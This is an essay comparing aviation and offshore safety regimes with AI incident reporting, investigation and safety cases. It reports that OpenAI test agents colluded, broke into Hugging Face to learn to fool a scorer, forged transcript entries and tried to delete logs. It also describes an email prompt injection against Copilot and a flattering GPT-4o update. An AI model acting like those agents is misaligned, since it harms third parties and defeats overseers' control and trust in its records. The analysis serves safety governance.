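### When to put numbers on the risk

Such an analysis leaves a company with dozens of possible problems and no ranking. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because doing so would require incident histories and other data that companies do not publish. Quantitative risk modelling could in principle provide a ranking. The analyst divides a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them. SaferAI, where one of the paper's authors works, has done this for cyberattacks that use AI. Cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attack steps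 and decades of data on real attacks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that loss of control has neither, that no catastrophic case has occurred, and that tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature to supply the probabilities.

Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities cannot, in principle, be assigned to software and people, because such probabilities require failures that follow a statistical pattern and theirs do not. They also cite the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

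The objection goes too far if it rules out every error rate for software. Knight and Leveson measured error rates for their 27 programs, and Rabanser and colleagues did so for AI agents. A measured rate is meaningful if the test tasks resemble those in real use, but it covers only the errors someone has defined and counted. The Mars lander's software could have passed any number of tests against its specification, because the specification left out the signal from the legs.

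STPA and related methods help a company discover problems, such as a stop order that could come too late or a policy that nobody is responsible for updating. Measurement is better for finding out how often a known problem occurs and whether it is getting worse. Nobody can currently give a credible figure for the overall probability that a company loses control of its AI systems, because too many of the steps that could lead to it are unknown.

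A company worried about late stops could run surprise drills in which a test agent makes a harmless change that should trigger an alarm. If the agent is stopped in time in 59 consecutive drills, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 20 comes too late, at least in incidents like the ones it rehearsed. If stops keep coming late, the drill records will show whether the warning, the diagnosis or the approval took too long.

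## From confidential pilot reports to AI incident reporting laws

Drills test how a company responds to incidents it has anticipated. Other weaknesses first appear in near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and often only the people who made the mistake know about them. Aviation has spent fifty years persuading these people to speak up. The new AI incident laws instead mostly require a report from the company after someone has been hurt.

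### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Everyone on board died. According to NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to TWA.

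The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So it asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on 15 April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

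Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

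The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the legal protection. The FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. If the FAA learns of the same breach in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as:

- the breach was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
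- the FAA has not found the pilot in breach of the rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the breach, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

This is a form of just culture, under which people can report honest errors without punishment but are still punished for recklessness. In Reason's terms, it protects people who report slips, lapses and mistakes, but not deliberate rule-breaking. The protection also doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of either to the authorities with the names still attached.

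NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and the total has passed 2.3 million. (The same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026, so not every month reaches 10,000.)

When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it cannot order them to. In 2023 it sent an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The markings met the official standard, but the airport accepted that a painted X might be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use by aircraft. Like the shaped controls of the 1940s, the planned fix would change what pilots see or touch.

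NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Aviation became safer for many reasons over the same decades, so the case for ASRS rests mainly on specific hazards that were reported and then fixed.

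### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

With more than two million reports, it is tempting to calculate how often things go wrong. The difficulty is that

number of reports = flights × incidents per flight × share of incidents reported,

and nobody knows the last factor. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses of some kind in a year and report 10% of them, which makes 100 reports. The next year a campaign encourages reporting, the number of near misses falls to 500, and pilots report 30%. NASA now receives 150 reports, half as many again, although the danger has halved.

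The number of reports also depends on the number of flights. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not mean that flying became 39% safer.

The public database is more selective still, containing fewer than 20% of reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA, which runs the database, does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Valid statistical conclusions about a population require probability sampling, as the National Academies explain, and people who choose to report are not a probability sample. NASA also surveyed pilots about safety incidents, but a review found that the survey data should not be used to measure safety rates or trends either, as Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*.

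A review of voluntary reports from business aviation by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) concludes that the reports are good at showing where risk is concentrated but cannot yet show how much it has changed. The same will be true of AI incident reports. If a regulator receives fewer of them next year, AI systems may be safer, or companies may have become less willing to report.

### What the AI laws require

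Two EU rules and two American state laws now cover serious AI incidents. The definitions and most of the deadlines below follow *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). In the second column, a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" is one of the most capable models, which the EU considers able to cause large-scale harm.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
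|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same serious incidents | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
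| To whom | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours (to an appropriate authority) if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
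| Near misses | No | No | One kind only | One kind only |
| Protection for individuals | EU whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law | Bans retaliation against staff who handle these risks | State's general whistleblower law |
| In force | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 2 August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The governor's office announced the New York deadline and recipient when she signed the act in December 2025. The starting date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version of the act set a far higher threshold, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, before lawmakers adopted California's definition.

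The first three kinds of incident in California's law all require harm. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk occurs and causes harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. Only the fourth kind covers an event before any harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

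A thief who copies a model's weights without injuring anyone therefore doesn't trigger the first clause. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 illustrates that an AI agent breaking into another company's computers doesn't automatically trigger the third clause either, because a break-in may not injure anyone. A safety engineer would want to hear about both kinds of event. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report such an event only if it fitted the clause on catastrophic harm or the one on deception.

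*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties include keeping logs for at least six months, so for now a provider may have to report a serious incident without having had any duty under the Act to keep the records that would explain it. The Act defines high-risk systems in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so a provider might even argue that Article 73 does not yet cover it.

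Even six months of logs may not be enough for AI agents, because an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory gradually, and the logs may be gone before anyone notices. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their answers included which tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much autonomy it had. The law requires logs but does not specify fields for tool calls or memory. The experts also warned that the reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

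California's SB 53 exempts companies' reports from public-records requests. Instead, it requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

### The missing near misses

A regulator that hears only about harm is slow to learn about weaknesses in AI systems. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 in 10,000 tasks and has a near miss in 1 in 100. Over its first 1,000 tasks, the company should expect about ten near misses, but the chance of any harm is less than 10%. Each near-miss report would be a chance to find the weakness before it causes harm, and the United crew's report could have given TWA the same chance.

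Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The gap partly reflects limited government capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) surveyed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential schemes.

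Volunteers have tried to fill the gap with the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation and collects cases where an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. It held 962 incidents by March 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). Its definition of an incident includes near misses, but it relies mainly on news reports, and journalists rarely hear about a failure that a company caught in time. They also seldom know enough about the technology to help another developer avoid the same fault. In 2023 the editors began to record official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one.

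Richards and colleagues mention one case that shows the value of better sources. Official investigators published detailed findings after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. A researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most AI incidents get no such investigation, so the database holds little comparable material.

AI companies already scan what goes into and comes out of their models, which was impossible in a 1970s cockpit, but this automatic monitoring may not be able to replace voluntary reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors alone would have missed those incidents or caught them late. The share that monitors miss could be even higher, because the data exclude incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.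 The incidents also include ordinary faults such as outages, so the figure for harmful behaviour by a model could be quite different.

Monitors can also raise more alerts than staff can check. ASRS handles its volume of reports by having experienced people read each one briefly and analyse only a minority in depth. An AI scheme would need similar triage, but would first have to decide what counts as one incident. A pilot misreading a chart is one event, but thousands of copies of a model may misread the same type of invoice on the same afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues list whether this is one incident or many among the open problems. One report with a good estimate of the number of cases is probably enough for learning, but the regulator needs the number to judge the harm.

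### Should reports be kept apart from liability?

The main argument for separation is that fear of punishment stops people from reporting. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, cite evidence that reporting drops sharply or stops when court proceedings threaten to expose contributors. They add that confidential reports tend to be more candid. The FAA drew the same conclusion when it handed report collection to NASA.

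Article 73 has the same problem the FAA first had, because a company must send its report to an authority that can also act against it. California's SB 53 is a little closer to the aviation model, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports while the Attorney General enforces the law. But it has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use a report against the person who sent it.

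Giving AI companies immunity in return for reporting incidents would serve the public poorly, because their position differs from that of pilots. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, and one who admits it may lose their career. An AI company has lawyers and money, decides what outsiders learn, and often leaves other people to bear the harm. Richards and colleagues found that accountability does not reliably follow even when everyone knows who built and ran a system. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and operator drew little or no formal response. The data come from the press and are not representative, but they give no reason to think that such companies already face too much pressure.

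The EU's aviation reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, has applied since November 2015 and requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours. An employer may not punish staff on the basis of such a report, and a state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only because someone reported it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. They are also limited by national criminal law, which still applies. The regulation is good evidence that lawmakers can combine compulsory reporting with just culture, but it does not show that the reports are frank, since someone who must report an event can still play down their own part in it.

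Both this regulation and the FAA's waiver mainly protect people who make mistakes at work. Neither frees an airline from liability when its aircraft crashes. The objection about powerful companies is therefore a good reason not to give immunity to AI companies, but it is not a reason to deny protection to their engineers.

Existing AI laws only partly protect engineers. Suppose an engineer at an AI company mistakenly gives an agent the wrong permissions. The agent deletes a customer's files, which are restored from a backup an hour later. SB 53 would protect her from retaliation if her job included managing critical safety risks and she reported that the company was creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. But she wants to report that she clicked the wrong box and that the next person will too. Whistleblower laws protect people who expose wrongdoing, usually by others, and lack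 the protection that just culture gives to people who admit their own errors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends both whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events, but even together these might not protect her.

Companies have a more reasonable fear about near misses. A near miss usually creates no liability by itself because nobody was harmed. But if a similar failure later injures someone, the victim's lawyer can use the old report to show that the company knew about the weakness. A legislature could forbid this use of the report while leaving all other evidence available, much as the FAA can still pursue a breach it discovers elsewhere. Victims would lose a document that might have won their case, but without the protection the company might never have written it. The protection seems worthwhile for near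 misses that a company reports promptly, but not for incidents in which someone was harmed.

Copying NASA's anonymity would be harder. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a failure could identify the company, and perhaps the team, to anyone who follows the industry. An AI scheme could still hide an engineer's name from the public, but her employer might well recognise the event, so she would need a law that forbids the employer to punish her for reporting it.

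## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

After an incident is reported to a regulator, someone still has to find out why it happened. Aviation has long had rules for who investigates and with what powers, but AI has no comparable arrangement. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to look into part of the case.

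### How aviation investigates accidents

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the annex in 1951 and has amended it many times since. The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators have unrestricted access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and other relevant material. They send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one, if possible within a year. Under the annex, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

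In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Congress separated the board completely from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because it often has to examine that department's decisions. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule, so it relies on recommendations. Lawyers cannot use the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages.

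The NTSB does depend on the companies it investigates. It usually asks the manufacturer and the airline to lend it engineers, because few outsiders know the aircraft as well. These engineers help to establish the facts, but they don't write the analysis, and the NTSB can remove a company that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information that the board had not yet checked. (Tesla said it had already withdrawn.)

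### Sorting the causes, in people and in AI agents

Investigators also need a way to identify causes beyond the actions of the last person at the controls. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it from Reason's Swiss cheese model and published it in 2000. The wheels-up landings of the 1940s could be classified as follows, although the last two entries are guesses about what an investigator might have found.

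- **Unsafe acts:** the copilot raises the wheels instead of the flaps.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** the two switches are identical and sit side by side.
- **Unsafe supervision:** commanders hear of earlier cases and keep sending crews up in the same cockpits.
- **Organisational influences:** the Army buys aircraft without checking whether crews can confuse the controls.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a counterpart for AI agents with three kinds of cause, and links each kind to the records an investigator would need.

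| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Those instructions, technical documentation, change logs, the connecting code and its logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent meets | The user's requests, web pages and other material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
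| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons), its responses and actions, and their timing |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. This avoids the main weakness of applying human-factors terms to AI by analogy, because the label describes what went wrong without implying a human cause such as fatigue. However, their table does not link cognitive errors to the material the agent read. An investigator would surely need that material, because she can't tell that an agent overlooked an error message unless she knows that the agent received one.

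A model's chain of thought can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden malicious instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised that they were and followed them anyway. A developer would probably fix these two faults differently.

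System factors can be hard to find even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update had combined several changes, including one to how the model learned from user feedback, and OpenAI concluded that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the flattery together. Users could see the flattery but not its cause. To test OpenAI's explanation, an investigator would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each change, reaching 1,024 for ten changes.

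OpenAI also disclosed that, before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other results looked good. That decision would fall under supervision or organisational influences in HFACS, but the framework for AI agents has no category for it. The framework covers what the developer built, but little about how managers decided it was ready.

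### Three outsiders at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of the outside inquiry and describes its terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which publishes the time-horizon estimates, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

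OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

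The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry.

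### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to one another. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some for days, so those that met could take on projects too large for a single agent. OpenAI's own report also suggests that impossible tasks contributed. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

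Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked another company, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the scorer.

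Earlier accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would probably not have removed the motive for the attack.

The evidence for this motive is fairly good but not conclusive. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

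Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of them carried on with it. James Reason would have called this a violation if a human worker had done it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, mainly because they could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 70 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

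That model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It once described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's software without making clear that the agent had disguised it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. This is another case of the dependent second reviewer problem, and a model from another company would have been only somewhat better.

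### The inquiry against the aviation standard

| | Aviation | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The state, under a legal duty | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Independence | A public body separate from the regulator and the companies | Unpaid outsiders who needed OpenAI for access and computing |
| Evidence | A legal right to recorders, wreckage and witnesses | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply |
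| Scope | The investigators follow the causes wherever they lead | Seven questions about 18 days |
| Company decisions | Included | Safeguards and OpenAI's response excluded |
| Publication | The investigators control the text | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Remedies | Public safety recommendations | Outside the scope |

OpenAI's right to redact seems to have done limited damage. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100, and it removed some technical figures. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Aviation also keeps some evidence confidential. For example, the NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, but the law imposes this restriction, not the airline.

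Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. The effect is hard to measure, and they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but NTSB investigators do not face it because they do not depend on being invited back.

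The public account of the incident would have been less complete if OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned for the investigation. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI calculated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly all the rest. They discovered only on this third visit that some agents had falsified their own records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, but an investigator with legal powers would not have depended on its willingness to do so.

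The narrow scope left the largest gap. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that they also used to leave one another messages. On 4 July, their heavy use of the system caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. It replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again through the copy.

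An accident investigator would treat the events before 7 July as a near miss and ask what the people who approved the restart knew about them. Wijk and colleagues report the sequence, but the terms they worked under did not allow them to judge the safeguards. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account on those questions. Forlini writes that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week late and had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

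In HFACS terms, the outside inquiry examined the unsafe acts and some of their preconditions, and left supervision and organisational influences to the company. Aviation investigators can examine managers' decisions without deciding who is liable, so aviation's rule against apportioning blame would not justify this division.

However, the investigators published only four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, about as long as aviation rules allow for a preliminary report. Final reports on air accidents often take more than a year, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

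### When the records themselves are false

Witnesses can lie or misremember, so accident investigators check their accounts against the flight recorder. A crew can sometimes switch a recorder off, but it can't easily make one record events that never happened. Some of OpenAI's agents found ways to falsify a transcript in roughly this way. To fool the scorer, they made it show a different command or result from the one the computer had actually run or returned.

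Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The investigators saw no case of an agent using the technique to hide something important, but they could not rule this out because a more skilful forgery would be harder to see.

The true number of transcripts with false entries is probably higher than 96, because the AI model that searched for them missed some known false entries. Investigators could estimate how many it missed by planting false entries in clean transcripts. If the model found 60 of 100 planted entries, the true total would be about 160 transcripts, at least for forgeries of the planted kinds.

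Storing the records more securely would only partly solve the problem. Many agents tried to edit or delete logs within their reach, but OpenAI kept the transcripts elsewhere, and the investigators found no sign that these attempts succeeded. The false entries got in earlier, because the agent tampered with what its computer reported and the transcript accurately stored the altered report. An investigator therefore needs a second record from a source the agent does not control, such as the network or the victim's own computers. Hugging Face published its own timeline, which Wijk and colleagues used for some technical details of the attack.

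The framework of Ezell and colleagues uses records of an agent's actions to identify all three kinds of cause, so false entries could mislead an investigator about any of them. The agents at OpenAI showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, which much of the inquiry relies on, but agents in a future incident may do so. Ezell and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning, even when nobody has tampered with it, does not always reflect the process that produced its actions.

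### Calls for investigators with legal powers

Critics argued that an inquiry is not independent if the company sets its questions and can edit the result. Some wanted a neutral body with access like the NTSB's and control over its own report. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports a similar complaint that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own incidents.

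Shortly before its work at OpenAI, METR called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and interviewed staff, but they could not run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope.

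One advantage of a voluntary inquiry is that people may speak more freely. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but a lawyer might have advised the same people to say less to an official with a subpoena. Barring the use of the report in damages claims, as aviation does, would reduce this problem. Investigators with legal powers can also still accept voluntary help. The NTSB works with the manufacturer's engineers, and it can issue a subpoena if a company refuses to cooperate.

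The United States has tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, could not compel testimony, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Senator Ed Markey has since proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that is much closer to the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, its five members would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and they would have to publish their findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) described a proposal with support from both parties.

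Markey's board may not have been able to investigate the Hugging Face incident, despite the board's name. SC Media describes its remit as attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a website that hosts AI models may be neither. ExecutiveGov describes a wider remit that includes other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". The GPT-4o update would almost certainly fall outside the remit under either description, because it did not involve a break-in. An aviation authority does not have this problem, because its duty to investigate depends on the harm or danger to an aircraft, not on the type of cause.

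A subpoena also cannot recover records that no longer exist. On 6 July, two days before the main incident began, OpenAI replaced its internal system and in doing so erased the messages that agents had left there. Ezell and colleagues note that some AI companies delete users' logs after about 30 days, and that approved customers can arrange for them to store nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation may follow. For the most serious incidents, a law could go further and forbid a company to delete logs, messages or the model itself until investigators have copied what they need, much as aviation authorities secure wreckage.

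## Safety cases from oil platforms to AI training runs

In some industries, a company must explain in advance why it expects its system to be safe enough for a stated use. It does this in a safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument and the evidence for it. Nuclear power, defence and other sectors have accepted safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies work towards writing safety cases before they continue to train their most capable models.

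### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from one of its two pumps for condensate, a liquid that forms from natural gas, and closed the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. That evening the other pump stopped. The night crew did not know the valve was missing, because its removal was on a separate work permit, so they started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded.

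Piper Alpha's firewalls could withstand a fire but not an explosion. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline while Piper Alpha burned, and the heat burst the gas pipelines connecting it to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 survived.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Until then, the government had written detailed rules for offshore equipment and sent inspectors to check compliance. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire and not noticed that its permit system was failing. Cullen concluded that detailed rules could not cover how each platform might fail, and that the operator was better placed to work this out. He therefore recommended requiring operators to identify the major hazards on their own platforms and show how they control them, including how the crew would shelter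 and escape.

He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Parliament approved new regulations in 1992. From November 1995, no platform could operate in British waters without a safety case that the Executive had accepted.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that a platform's crew can shelter from a gas fire for an hour. The evidence might be a test in which the shelter's walls survived an hour of flames. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that valves will cut off the gas, so no fire will outlast the walls. This holds only if the valves close and neighbouring platforms stop pumping. A reader who knows these assumptions can check whether they are still true.

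*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the writer of a safety case must also say where the system ends and under what conditions it is safe. An oil platform has a fixed location and a known purpose, but people use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything, so a safety case for such a model usually covers a narrower claim.

The easiest claim to argue is that a model is too weak to do a particular kind of harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes such arguments, which rest on tests of what the model can do. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for applying them to hacking. A much simplified example for a small, cheap model might look like this.

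| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Used through the company's own service, this version of the model cannot break into an ordinary business network by itself |
| Argument | A model that fails at tasks much easier than a real break-in will also fail at a real break-in |
| Evidence about the tasks | Security professionals compared the practice tasks with real break-ins and judged them much easier |
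| Evidence about the model | The model failed all 300 attempts at the practice tasks |
| Evidence about the testing | A separate team tried to raise the score with better tools and instructions, and could not |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model or retrains it, and it did not fail the tests on purpose |

The 300 failures are out of date as soon as the company improves the model, because they describe only the version it tested. The separate team's result may be out of date even sooner, since someone can invent better tools for the same model. The professionals' comparison stays valid longer because it depends on the tasks and on how companies defend their networks.

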